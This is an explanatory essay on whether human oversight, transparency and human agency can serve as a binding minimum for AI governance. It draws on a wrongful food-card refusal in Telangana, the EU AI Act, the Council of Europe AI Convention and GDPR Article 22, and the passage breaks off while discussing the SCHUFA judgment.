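# Human Oversight, Transparency and Human Agency as a Shared Minimum for AI Governance

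## The main AI governance instruments and the three principles

An AI governance regime is the set of laws, treaties, standards and official guidance that a state or group of states uses to steer artificial intelligence. Governments have built such regimes quickly since 2019, and three principles recur in them: people must be able to oversee AI systems, the systems must be transparent, and their use must preserve human agency. The three are candidates for a baseline, a minimum that every regime must meet and may exceed. The strength of each candidate depends partly on which documents contain it, who adopted them, and whether they are legally binding.

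### A refused food card in Telangana

Bismillah Bee is a widow in Hyderabad, the capital of the Indian state of Telangana, who peels garlic for a living. Her household used to get up to 12 kilograms of rice at one rupee a kilogram, compared with a market price of about 40. The state cancelled her food card in 2016, left her renewal application undecided for four years, and rejected it in 2021 on the mistaken grounds that the family owned a car. According to the Pulitzer Center's *How an Algorithm Denied Food to Thousands of Poor in India’s Telangana* (2024), a government system called Samagra Vedika had matched her husband, a rickshaw puller named Syed Ali, to a car owner named Syed Hyder Ali.

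Amnesty International (2024) explains entity resolution, the technique behind such matches. Telangana keeps records of ration cards, vehicles, land and electricity connections in separate databases, which can spell the same name differently. The software first discards pairs of records that clearly do not match and groups the similar ones. It then scores each remaining pair on how likely the two records are to describe the same person, and clusters the pairs it accepts. If a cluster breaks an eligibility rule, such as the rule against owning a four-wheeler, the system tags the claimant as ineligible. A looser threshold for a match catches more claimants who hide cars, but also wrongly flags more people like Syed Ali.

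Human oversight means arrangements that let people understand, question, correct or stop an AI system. On paper, Bee already had this protection. Officials had to consult Samagra Vedika before deciding, but they could overrule it if they gave reasons and evidence. They needed neither to accept its result, and nobody visited her home. To help her, oversight would have required an official with the time and the duty to check who owned the car.

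Transparency means giving a particular audience true and usable information about an AI system, its use or its decisions. For Bee, that would have meant timely notice with the registration number of the car she supposedly owned. Instead, she had to find the number with help from a local non-profit and then trace the real owner. Outside experts needed different information and did not get it either. The state's IT department refused to release the source code because the vendor, Posidex, had rights over it, and Amnesty International could not complete its own audit because it lacked access to the software.

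Human agency is people's capacity to form their own aims, choose among real options and act on the choice. It is the hardest of the three principles to identify in this case, but it matters at the end. When Bee produced her proof, the officials admitted the error and then refused her on a new ground, family income, which the reporters found was also wrong. She had the relevant facts by then, but protecting her agency would have required a procedure in which her evidence could change the result.

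Nobody knows how common her experience was. Telangana cancelled more than 1.86 million cards between 2014 and 2019 without notice. In April 2022 India's Supreme Court ordered field checks of the cards deleted since 2016, and by July the state had processed 205,734 applications for re-verification and approved 15,471 of them, or 7.5%. That figure covers only people who applied, and an approval does not prove that the software caused the first refusal, so the Pulitzer Center article reads too much into it by treating it as a minimum rate of wrongful rejection. The state's own figure, under 5%, is for a narrower error, attaching a house or vehicle to the wrong person.

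Jayesh Ranjan, the state's senior official responsible for information technology, defended the system, telling the reporters that the old in-person checks depended on officials' discretion, were opaque and led to corruption. Officials in India do have a long record of diverting welfare benefits. Automated systems have also caused problems outside Telangana. *How to hold algorithms accountable in India* (Rebelo, 2025) discusses the case alongside a family database in the state of Haryana that marked living people as dead. *Balancing efficiency and public interest* (Nicolás and Sampaio, 2024) found that automation in Brazil sped up the granting of social benefits but also increased automatic denials. Rest of World's *Brazil’s AI-powered social security app is wrongly rejecting claims* (2025) reports that the system rejected a former sugarcane worker's retirement claim because it had identified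 her as a man.

### Values, principles and rules

Ranjan called Samagra Vedika "transparent and accountable", while its critics call it opaque. Both can appeal to transparency because it is still only a principle.

A value is something people hold to be good, such as dignity or freedom from hunger. A principle turns a value into a direction for conduct, such as that people should be able to correct automated refusals. A legal rule specifies what a principle leaves open, including who must do what, by when, and what happens if they don't. An example of a rule would be "An official must send written notice, naming the record relied on, thirty days before cancelling a food card, and a cancellation without notice is void." Bee could have relied on that rule in court. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin drew a similar distinction in 1967. He argued that a rule either applies to a case or does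 not, while a principle has weight, and a judge may find that another principle outweighs it. Governments can therefore sign up to the same principle and write very different rules, or none.

The instruments also differ in legal force. Soft law consists of commitments that states or companies adopt without being legally bound by them. A state that ignores soft law may face embarrassment or questions from its peers, but no court will order it to comply. Binding law creates legal duties, though often not immediately. The adoption of a law, its entry into force and the start of its various duties can be years apart. Several confusions about AI law come from treating these dates as the same.

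A principle can appear in binding law, and soft law can be quite detailed. Soft-law provisions can also become binding. The Council of Europe's treaty took its definition of an AI system almost word for word from the OECD's non-binding principles, and the EU's AI Act took the same definition with small changes.

### The soft-law instruments

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich democracies, adopted its AI Principles in May 2019 and revised them in May 2024. The principles are not binding, and several governments outside the organisation also adhere to them. Transparency has its own principle, while human agency and oversight appear as safeguards under the principle on human rights and democratic values.

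UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, has a far wider membership. Its 193 member states adopted the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in November 2021. The Recommendation is also soft law, although UNESCO asks members to report on what they have done to implement it. It lists four values and ten principles, and the principles include human oversight and transparency. The UN General Assembly's later resolutions on AI are also non-binding.

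In September 2021, an expert committee under China's Ministry of Science and Technology issued the Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence. The norms are guidance without penalties, but their wording on control is among the strongest anywhere: people should be free to refuse an AI service, to leave an interaction with it, and to shut the system down.

### The binding instruments

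China's enforceable AI law is in separate regulations that the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, has issued with other ministries. These regulations address one type of service at a time and bind companies that offer those services in China. Rules on recommendation algorithms took effect in March 2022, on synthetic media in January 2023, on generative AI services in August 2023, and on labelling AI-generated content in September 2025.

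South Korea chose a single statute instead. The National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act in December 2024, and it came into force on 22 January 2026. The Act binds companies and sets extra duties for "high-impact" AI in fields such as health care and lending, but the government has promised to hold off on fines for at least the first year.

The EU AI Act is the most elaborate of these instruments. The European Parliament and the Council of the EU adopted it in 2024, and it entered into force on 1 August 2024. As a regulation, it applies directly in every member state without national legislation. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an official guide to the law, describes four levels of risk. The Act bans nine practices, places heavy duties on "high-risk" systems and lighter ones on a third group, and leaves the rest mostly unregulated. To explain why rules are needed, the Commission gives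 the example of a person who cannot find out whether an AI system has treated their application for a public benefit unfairly.

In the summer of 2026 the EU amended the Act through the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a regulation signed on 8 July that postponed duties including human oversight. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) gives 24 July as the date of publication, with entry into force three days later, less than a week before most of the high-risk duties were due to start. The timetable is now as follows.

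| Date | What applies from then |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | General provisions and the first eight bans |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose AI models; most provisions on governance and penalties |
| 2 August 2026 | Most other rules |
| 2 December 2026 | Ban on AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material; marking of AI-generated content by systems that were on the market before August 2026 |
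| 2 December 2027 | Duties for high-risk uses, including decisions on public benefits |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices |

High-risk systems already on the market before the relevant date are exempt from the duties unless their design changes significantly. Those intended for public authorities must comply even without such a change, but the deadline is 2 August 2030. For someone in Bee's position, this means a European welfare office could lawfully run an older matching system for almost four more years without meeting the Act's oversight requirement, though data protection law and ordinary administrative law would still apply.

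The official reason for the delay is that the technical standards companies could have used to show compliance were not ready. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), an implementation timeline last updated in October 2026, the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The first harmonised standard, on quality management, came out only in October 2026. According to the preamble to the European Union's amending regulation, keeping the old date would also have raised costs too far. The EU therefore postponed the duty of human oversight but kept it in the law.

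The remaining instrument is a treaty, the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, adopted it in May 2024 and opened it for signature that September. The convention contains articles on individual autonomy and on transparency and oversight, and states from any continent may join. Wahl describes it as "a common baseline" in *Anniversary of CoE's AI Convention*, and on paper it comes closest to a binding international minimum.

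The Convention is not yet in force. The Council of Europe (2026) counted 21 signatories when Albania signed on 15 June, among them the United States, Japan, Canada and Uruguay. The EU signed as a bloc, so countries such as France and Germany are not listed separately. Signing commits a state to little more than not undermining the treaty. To be bound, a state has to ratify it, and as of late October 2026 the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* showed a single ratification, by the EU on 15 May. The Convention needs five ratifications, at least three of them from member states of the Council of Europe. The EU is not a member state, so at least three of the remaining four must come from states that are. The treaty takes effect at least three months after the fifth ratification, so even if all four had ratified in the first days of December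 2026, it could not have taken effect before April 2027.

The Convention's reach will also vary from party to party. Article 3 requires every party to apply it to public authorities and to private actors working on their behalf (Council of the European Union, 2024). For other private companies, a party must address the risks but may choose how. Norway has declared that it will apply the treaty's principles to them, while Ukraine has promised "other appropriate measures". The EU, the only one to have ratified the Convention so far, will rely chiefly on the AI Act, whose high-risk duties have not started.

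### What the documents mean by "human-centred"

Nearly all these instruments, or the official statements around them, call for AI that is "human-centred", "human-centric" or "people-centred", but few define the term. The preamble to the AI Act comes closest, stating that AI should be a tool for people, with human well-being as its ultimate aim. In 2019 the OECD used "human-centred values" as a heading for human rights, fairness and the rule of law, and in 2024 it replaced that heading with one that names them directly. The Chinese norms use the expression *yi ren wei ben*, roughly "taking people as the root", which can refer as easily to the people as a whole as to individuals with their own claims.

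In all these uses, AI is the means and human welfare is the end. They leave open whose welfare comes first and who judges it. In EU documents the term also has a commercial side, since one stated aim of the AI Act is to promote the "uptake" of human-centric AI.

The label "human-centred" also does not guarantee any of the three principles. Telangana's government could consistently apply it to Samagra Vedika, because the system's stated purpose was to keep subsidised grain for the poor and away from cheats. Bee did not object to that purpose, but she wanted someone to check who owned the car.

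## What it means to call a principle non-negotiable

In everyday use, something is non-negotiable if nobody may give it up in exchange for something else. A government could promise never to bargain away human oversight and still suspend it during a war, exempt its intelligence services, or withdraw from the treaty that requires it. Lawyers and philosophers have several more precise concepts, and a principle can satisfy one but not another.

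### Three ideas from international law

The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a UN treaty of 1966, allows a state to suspend some of its duties temporarily, which is called derogation. Under Article 4, a state may do this only in an officially proclaimed emergency that threatens the life of the nation, and only as far as the situation strictly requires. Even then, it may not suspend the non-derogable rights, which are set out in seven articles and include the right to life, freedom from torture and slavery, and freedom of thought, conscience and religion.

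A principle can be called non-negotiable and still allow some limits. According to the UN Human Rights Committee's *General Comment 29, States of Emergency (article 4)* (2001), a state may limit some non-derogable rights, which it cannot suspend even in an emergency. It can restrict how people practise a religion, for example, if it meets the conditions in the Covenant, the treaty the Committee monitors. The Committee also says that rights are on the non-derogable list for different reasons. Some, like the ban on torture, are fundamental to international law as a whole. Others, like the ban on jailing people who cannot fulfil a contract, are there because no emergency could make it necessary to suspend them. Human oversight of welfare decisions might qualify for the second reason, since it is hard to think of a war or flood in which the state would need to stop people from proving that a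 decision was based on a mistake, such as a record of a car they don't own.

A peremptory norm, or *jus cogens*, ranks above ordinary international law. Article 53 of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) defines it as a norm that the international community of states as a whole accepts as allowing no derogation, and that only a later norm of the same rank can change. A treaty that conflicts with such a norm is void, so two states cannot permit slavery by treaty. The UN's International Law Commission concluded in *Peremptory norms of general international law (jus cogens)* (2022) that acceptance by "a very large and representative majority" of states is enough. A state is bound by the norm even if it objected from the start. This matters for any AI baseline because a few governments may always reject it.

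The Commission lists eight examples but does not regard the list as complete. Six prohibit aggression, genocide, crimes against humanity, slavery, torture, and racial discrimination and apartheid. The other two are the basic rules of humanitarian law and the right of self-determination. None of them concerns AI, but a state that used AI to commit one of these wrongs would still breach the norm.

The minimum core obligation applies to economic and social rights, which cost money to fulfil. A separate UN covenant lets states achieve these rights gradually, as their resources allow. The UN Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, which monitors the covenant, reasoned in *General comment No. 3* (1990) that the treaty would be largely pointless if it required only gradual progress. Every state must therefore secure at least the minimum essential level of each right. If a significant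 number of people lack essential food, the state is presumed to be in breach. It can cite a lack of resources, but it must then show that it has made every effort to use all the resources it has to meet these minimum obligations first.

A minimum core is therefore less than absolute, and mainly shifts the burden of proof. The Asia Pacific Forum, a network of national human rights institutions, concedes that the core of a right can be hard to specify for a particular country, but defends the idea because it puts that core ahead of all other policy and economic aims. Bismillah Bee's rice is close to the Committee's first example. Her wish for an official to check who owned the car is less close to it, because the check is a way of protecting the rice.

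### Two ideas from philosophy

The libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick distinguished goals from side constraints in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). Suppose a welfare office could stop all human review for a month and use the time to train its reviewers, so that far fewer people lose benefits by mistake over the following year. If human review is a goal, the office should go ahead, because there will be more good review in total. If it is a side constraint, the office may not, because a constraint limits what anyone may do now, whatever they would achieve by breaking it. Nozick left open whether a constraint gives way when the alternative is a catastrophe. He also thought that taxing earnings was on a par with forced labour and would have objected to the subsidised rice, so anyone who borrows the structure of his theory needs different constraints.

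Lexical priority comes from John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1971). It ranks principles the way a dictionary orders words, where the second letter matters only between words that share the first. Rawls put basic liberties above economic gains, so that extra income could not justify giving up a liberty. He also warned that the lower principles never come into play unless the top one has a limited scope and makes demands that people can fully meet. Human oversight is open-ended, because a government can always hire one more reviewer. If oversight had lexical priority over everything else, the government might keep hiring reviewers and never buy the rice.

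### Baselines and red lines

A baseline requires something wherever AI is used, such as a notice or a reviewer, whereas a red line forbids only particular uses. The Global Call for AI Red Lines, a civil society campaign launched in September 2025, asks governments to agree on red lines by the end of 2026. Its organisers define them as prohibitions on uses or behaviours too dangerous to permit "under any circumstances". They endorse no specific line, but their examples include letting AI decide whether to launch nuclear weapons and using it for mass surveillance.

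Civil society groups made more definite requests at the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in July 2026. The Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026) contains the joint position of five coalitions, which wanted prohibitions or moratoria on biometric mass surveillance, social scoring that leads to adverse treatment, manipulative design, AI that enables lethal force or selects targets without meaningful human control, and AI that meaningfully helps with chemical, biological or nuclear threats. The coalitions would derive these lines from human rights law, by asking whether a use could be justified as lawful, necessary and proportionate. This differs from the Global Call's approach because proportionality depends on the circumstances.

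The coalitions reserved the phrase "non-negotiable requirements" for a separate set of baseline norms on labour practices, ecological sustainability, public accountability and the fair distribution of value. So people who say "non-negotiable" may mean either a baseline or a red line, and the wording of a demand does not always make clear which. For instance, one of the Global Call's examples is a ban on developing AI that people cannot shut down at once if they lose control of it, which also amounts to a requirement to build an off switch.

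It is more useful to separate the two by how a government complies. A government can obey a ban on social scoring simply by not doing it, but to provide human oversight it has to hire officials, train them and give them time, year after year. Money for that can run out, which makes it harder to state such a baseline in absolute terms. This is probably one reason most of the International Law Commission's examples are prohibitions.

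### Four tests

These ideas suggest four questions to ask about any principle in a legal text.

1. Does it apply in every domain? Peremptory norms do, including in war.
2. Can anyone trade it for other goods? A side constraint rules this out, while a minimum core allows it only to a state that can prove it had no choice.
3. Can a state suspend it in an emergency? This is what non-derogable rights exclude.
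4. Can a state opt out? Persistent objection does not release a state from a peremptory norm, but most treaties bind only the states that join.

The EU AI Act and the Council of Europe's AI Convention both fail the test of domain because they deliberately exclude some uses of AI. Article 2(3) of the AI Act excludes systems sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, even if a private contractor does the work. The Act still covers a face-matching tool that an intelligence service shares with an ordinary police force, because the tool isn't used exclusively for those purposes.

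Two of the Convention's three exclusions concern security and defence, while the third covers most research and development on systems not yet available for use. Article 3 lets a party exempt activities "related to the protection of its national security interests", on the understanding that those activities respect international law, including human rights law. "Related to" is much looser than "exclusively". National defence is outside the treaty, which the European Commission (2025) traces to the Statute of the Council of Europe, the organisation's founding treaty. The EU's powers are similarly limited, since its treaties leave national security to the member states. The exclusions therefore partly reflect the limits of what these two organisations can regulate, and do not show that governments think military and intelligence services need no oversight. They still leave a gap that some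 other law would have to fill.

Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) calls the national security clause a "blanket exemption". While the treaty was still in draft, ECNL (2023), a European civil society law organisation, had argued against blanket exceptions because existing human rights treaties let states restrict rights for security only if each restriction has a clear legal basis and is necessary and proportionate. "Blanket" fairly describes the exemption from the Convention's own duties, but human rights law still applies to the excluded activities. Someone flagged by a security service's algorithm could still complain of a privacy violation, but could not rely on the Convention's requirement that affected people receive enough information to contest a decision.

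To derogate from the Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a government has to proclaim an emergency, keep its measures to what is strictly necessary, notify the other parties and work towards a return to normal. It can rely on the security exclusions in the two AI instruments without doing any of this, and the exclusions never expire. In security matters, the AI instruments therefore protect human oversight less than the Covenant protects a derogable right such as freedom of assembly.

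The Convention is also looser for private companies. Vladislava Stoyanova (2025), a law scholar at Lund University, compared the published drafts in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. The early drafts applied to both public and private actors, but the negotiators removed that wording in the draft of July 2023. The final text lets each party choose its measures and revise that choice at any time. The official commentary, which Stoyanova quotes, accepts voluntary measures. A government could therefore respond to banks' automated loan refusals with a voluntary code, even though the treaty is binding. But it could not ignore the risks or use the flexibility to cut back its existing human rights duties. The European Commission has proposed that the EU take the stricter option and apply the treaty's principles and obligations to private actors as well.

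The results on the other three tests are more mixed.

| Test | EU AI Act | Council of Europe Convention |
|---|---|---|
| Can anyone trade the principle for other goods? | Companies cannot. The EU's legislators can, and in 2026 they postponed the oversight duty partly to limit costs. | To a degree. Parties must have "adequate" transparency and oversight, fitted to the context and risk. |
| Can a state suspend it in an emergency? | Authorities can briefly allow a high-risk system into use before the usual checks are complete, but only if they conclude that it meets the requirements. | The treaty has no emergency clause, though the security exclusion leaves little need for one. |
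| Can a state opt out? | Member states cannot, apart from special arrangements for Ireland and Denmark on some policing rules. | A party can make no reservations, except one for federal states, but can leave at three to four months' notice. |

Neither the AI Act nor the Convention makes any of the three principles a peremptory norm or gives it lexical priority, and the soft-law instruments are weaker still. The AI Act comes closest to a side constraint, but only for companies. Once the high-risk duties apply, a company selling a high-risk system cannot offer regulators better accuracy in place of human oversight, but legislators can still weigh that duty against costs. The Convention is more like a minimum core, since every party must provide some oversight and may provide more, but a party that falls short does not face the burden of proof that a minimum core would impose. Although the Convention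 has no emergency clause, its principles are less secure than the Covenant's non-derogable rights because a state can leave the Convention whenever it likes. The Human Rights Committee concluded in 1997, after North Korea had tried to withdraw from the Covenant, that no party to the Covenant can do so.

### Twelve missiles in thirty seconds

Some military cases are hard for any principle of oversight, so excluding military uses is not necessarily timid. Suppose a warship's radar picks up twelve missiles 27 kilometres away, approaching at 900 metres per second. They will arrive in 30 seconds. The ship's defences can track all twelve and fire at them automatically. If an officer must approve each interception and needs five seconds for each, she can approve six at most. The other six missiles may hit the ship and kill some of the 200 people on board, whom the approval rule was supposed to protect.

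The navy could give up on oversight here or move it to an earlier point. Before the ship enters dangerous waters, the captain decides whether to switch on the automatic mode, in which direction, for how long and against what. The captain might limit it to objects that are on course to hit the ship and faster than any crewed aircraft in the area. An officer watches the system and can stop it. Nobody approves individual shots, but people have decided what the system may shoot at, and they answer for the result.

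A sceptic could object, with some reason, that this stretches the word "oversight" to cover any machine its owner has configured. In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado jet and killed both crew members. The British Ministry of Defence's inquiry found that the Patriot's software had misclassified the plane as a type of missile that homes in on radar. The criteria for recognising such missiles were too broad, and the plane's identification signal had probably failed. The battery's crew had followed their procedures when they fired.

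Both kinds of oversight failed in the Tornado case. People had set the criteria in advance, but badly, and human involvement at the moment of firing did not save the crew. Moving oversight earlier helps only if the limits are tight and somebody has tested them against the mistakes the system is likely to make. Exempting defensive systems as a class also helps little. The Global Call's example of a red line on autonomous weapons covers those "used for killing a human" without meaningful human control. An interceptor built to destroy missiles seems to fall outside that red line, yet this one killed two people. States negotiating over autonomous weapons have the same difficulty deciding where to draw the line.

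### Thin principles and detailed ones

The missile case illustrates a general dilemma. A principle without exceptions has to be thin, a word the political philosopher Michael Walzer uses for the minimal morality that different societies share. "People must remain in control of AI" needs no exceptions, and the ship's captain satisfies it. But Telangana's government could also claim to satisfy it, because its officials had the power to overrule Samagra Vedika. A more detailed principle would be "An official must check the facts before an automated decision does anyone serious harm." That would have helped Bee, but a ship whose captain followed it would be sunk. Drafters can add exceptions for such cases, but governments then have to negotiate each one.

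Even bans can have exceptions. The AI Act forbids the police to use live facial recognition in public places, except to find kidnapping victims, prevent terrorist attacks and locate suspects in certain serious crimes. Before the EU adopted the Act, Chatham House, a London think tank, argued that human rights law does not support a flat ban on facial recognition. It recommends human rights as a "flexible baseline" for AI and treats the idea that they are absolutist as a myth. That is right about most rights, including privacy and freedom of assembly, but too sweeping because the ban on torture allows no balancing.

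The Convention's negotiators mostly chose abstract wording. Stoyanova found that early drafts gave people a right to human review and a right to know when they were dealing with an AI system, but the final text contains neither as an individual right. A study before the negotiations had predicted that states would be more willing to join a treaty of broad principles. Stoyanova argues that abstract wording does not have to mean weaker duties, because lawyers can interpret the treaty in the light of human rights law, although she accepts that the negotiators lowered the concrete level of protection. This would be a considerable loss for someone in Bee's position. A right to human review would have let her demand one at the food office counter, whereas she could have asked for much less under requirements for "adequate" oversight.

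The best reply to the dilemma is that a principle can be absolute in its purpose and flexible in its means. The two UN committees already reason this way. The UN Human Rights Committee accepts that a state in an emergency may change how its courts and complaints procedures work, if the situation strictly requires it, but insists that people still have an effective remedy. The UN Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights lets each state choose its means but keeps the final judgement on whether they are appropriate.

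For human oversight, the fixed purpose might be that people who understand a system can prevent or correct its serious errors, and that someone answers for the errors they miss. The captain could achieve this with tight limits set in advance. A bank that blocks suspicious card payments within a second could do it with a phone line that unblocks them the same day. Telangana could have sent someone to visit each household before cancelling its card. None of them could argue that their system is so accurate, or so cheap, that nobody needs the power to correct it.

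This avoids only part of the dilemma. The purpose is still fairly thin, and any government can announce that its chosen means achieve it, as Jayesh Ranjan did when he called Samagra Vedika accountable. So the reply depends on whether somebody outside the government can test such claims. The UN committees do this for their covenants, though they cannot enforce their conclusions. Under the AI Convention, the parties will report to a conference of their own representatives and settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means. Each party must also set up at least one independent domestic body with enough powers and expertise to oversee compliance. In a case like Telangana's, such a body would need to find out how often officials had overruled the software and how many minutes they had for each family.

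## Human oversight: what it requires and whether it works

Officials in Telangana had the power to overrule Samagra Vedika, but this did not help Bismillah Bee. A rule that only requires a person to be involved is therefore too weak to serve as a baseline. A useful rule must specify when that person acts, what they know and what they can change. Some experiments also suggest that people can oversee AI systems poorly even under good conditions.

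### In the loop, on the loop, in command

With a human in the loop, a person must approve every recommendation the system makes before it takes effect. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and steps in if something looks wrong. Human-in-command means that people decide whether to use the system, for what purpose and within what limits, and can withdraw it. An EU expert group popularized these terms in its 2019 ethics guidelines. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) uses "over the loop" for a person who sets the objectives and reviews overall performance, which is close to human-in-command.

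In Telangana, a human in the loop would be an official who signs each cancellation of a food card. A human on the loop would watch the weekly totals and halt the software if cancellations suddenly doubled. A minister who decided never to use name-matching software for food cards would be in command. The arrangements can be combined. On the warship with twelve missiles approaching, the captain was in command and the officer at the screen was on the loop.

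Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025), in *AI and Human Oversight*, match these models to risk, recommending a person in the loop when a system poses high or medium risk and on the loop when the risk is low. This works for their clinical trial examples, where a researcher has time to check which patients the software has selected, but less well for missile defence, where the risk is high and there is too little time to approve each action. The categories also overlap. Their example of human-in-command, a researcher who approves, modifies or rejects the system's predictions, is hard to distinguish from a human in the loop.

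These models date from a time when systems produced one output at a time for a person. With AI agents that carry out long series of actions, people rely more on limits set in advance, automated monitors and records they can check afterwards.

### What an overseer needs

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, assume that oversight mainly serves to reduce risk. An overseer can do that only if she meets four conditions.

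A human overseer needs causal power, the ability to change what the system does or what follows from it. A broken stop button or an objection that her office always ignores is only a "pseudo-option". She also needs epistemic access, or enough knowledge of the situation to recognise a risk and know what would reduce it. She needs self-control, the ability to choose a course of action and carry it out. She may lack it if she has hardly slept, or if her job is too dull for any normal person to keep paying attention. Finally, she needs fitting intentions. A racist who oversees a university admissions system could have the other three qualities and use them to overturn the system's decisions whenever it ranks applicants of colour highly.

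On this account, the first three conditions together make a person morally responsible for the outcome. An effective overseer is therefore morally responsible and also wants to do the job properly. All four conditions can be met to different degrees, and Sterz and colleagues leave open how much is enough because overseeing a factory robot and overseeing an admissions tool have different requirements.

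The Telangana officials had causal power but little epistemic access. Their incentives also favoured accepting the software's result, since only overruling it required reasons and evidence. Sterz and colleagues specifically warn about this arrangement. Accountability usually makes overseers more careful, but overseers who must file a report each time they override the system may stop overriding it. One remedy is to require reasons whether the official accepts or overrules the result. Another is to show her the result only after she has formed her own view of the case, so that it does not influence how she reads the file.

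Philosophers working on autonomous weapons have instead asked what the whole arrangement of people and machines must be like. Campaigners and diplomats had been calling for "meaningful human control" over such weapons without a clear account of what it meant. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) supplied one with two necessary conditions, tracking and tracing.

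Tracking requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it and to the relevant facts. The test, which they adapt from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, is whether the system would have behaved differently in the right way if the facts or the reasons had been different. They give the example of image software that seemed to distinguish wolves from huskies but had learned to look for snow in the background, so it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf. Samagra Vedika had a similar fault. The state's reason for refusing a card was that the family owned a car, but the software responded to the similarity between two names.

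Tracing requires that people can follow an outcome back to at least one person who helped design or use the system and who properly understood both what it could do and their own responsibility for it. That person need not be on duty at the time. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car when it crashes, but we blame him for the crash because he chose to drink earlier. The condition fails if, for example, the vendor's engineers who understand how the matching works don't know what losing a food card means, and the officials who do know don't understand the matching.

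A system can meet both conditions without anyone approving individual decisions, so this account fits the warship better than a rule about humans in the loop. But it has limits as a baseline. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that a system under meaningful human control may still serve a bad purpose, and that people can disagree about whose reasons the system should track. Two governments could therefore both accept the tracking condition but apply it to quite different people's reasons.

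### The EU AI Act, step by step

The AI Act divides responsibility for oversight between the provider, which develops a high-risk system, and the deployer, which uses it. Article 14 is mainly about the provider. The current version, reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 14*, first requires the provider to design the system so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. Under the second paragraph, oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from reasonably foreseeable misuse. Under the third, the oversight measures must fit the system's risks, autonomy and context. The provider can build them into the system, specify them for the deployer to carry out, or do both.

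The fourth paragraph lists five things the overseers must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". These abilities match the conditions of Sterz and colleagues fairly well.

| What the overseer must be able to do | Condition it mainly serves |
|---|---|
| Understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for malfunctions | Epistemic access |
| Stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence speaks against it | Epistemic access and self-control |
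| Interpret the output correctly | Epistemic access |
| Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Causal power |
| Interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar, so that it halts safely | Causal power |

The duty on automation bias is the weakest of the five, because a person can be aware of a bias and still not resist it. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) turns the paragraph into questions an employer could answer. Does more than one person oversee each case? Can the overseer fix a ranking or correct a CV that the software has misread, or may she intervene only in exceptional cases defined beforehand?

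The fifth paragraph adds a two-person check for remote biometric identification, such as cameras that compare faces in a crowd with a watch list. Before the deployer acts on a match, at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority must each verify it separately. The preamble, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, gives the reason that an incorrect match can have serious consequences for the person identified. But the check does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if EU or national law considers it disproportionate. A false match in these fields can get someone detained or deported, so the exception can remove the check where people need it most.

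The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to follow the provider's instructions and to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Deployers must also monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months. If they have reason to think that the system poses a risk even when used as instructed, they must suspend its use and inform the provider and the regulator. Police who use facial recognition on recorded footage may not make a decision that harms someone legally based on the match alone.

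The legal requirements for "support" and "authority" are useful because they go beyond what Article 14 can achieve through design. Still, Article 26 leaves deployers free to organise their own resources and sets no minimum time per case. A company with a CV-ranking tool could give one trained recruiter 400 applications to review in an afternoon and argue that it has complied. Neither article mentions the overseer's intentions. Sterz and colleagues describe a recruiter who has to guard against unfairness and also invite only the best candidates. These duties conflict if she can correct an unfair ranking only by inviting people the software scored lower.

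*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes ways regulators could test compliance, from simple checklists to costly experiments on whether the oversight works. A regulator can use a checklist to confirm that an override button exists. It could test whether reviewers press the button when they should by adding files with known mistakes to their queue, much as airports show baggage inspectors images of fake weapons on their X-ray screens.

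### GDPR Article 22 and the SCHUFA judgment

Articles 14 and 26 place duties on companies and public bodies, but they give a rejected applicant no right to demand that a person look at her case. For that she has to turn to the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that rests solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. This right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. In the contract and consent cases, the person can still obtain human intervention, express her point of view and contest the decision. A law that authorises automated decisions must contain suitable safeguards of its own.

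Companies could try to get around the word "solely" by adding a person who approves whatever the software produces. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) considered a two-company version of this in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. A lender refused a loan to a woman, whom the judgment calls OQ, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA what data it held and asked it to erase some that she said was incorrect. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its clients made the actual decisions.

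If SCHUFA was right, OQ could not find out how her score worked from either SCHUFA or the lender. SCHUFA did not have to tell her about automated decisions because it had made none, and the lender generally didn't know how the score worked. The German court hearing her case asked the CJEU whether the score itself could count as the decision.

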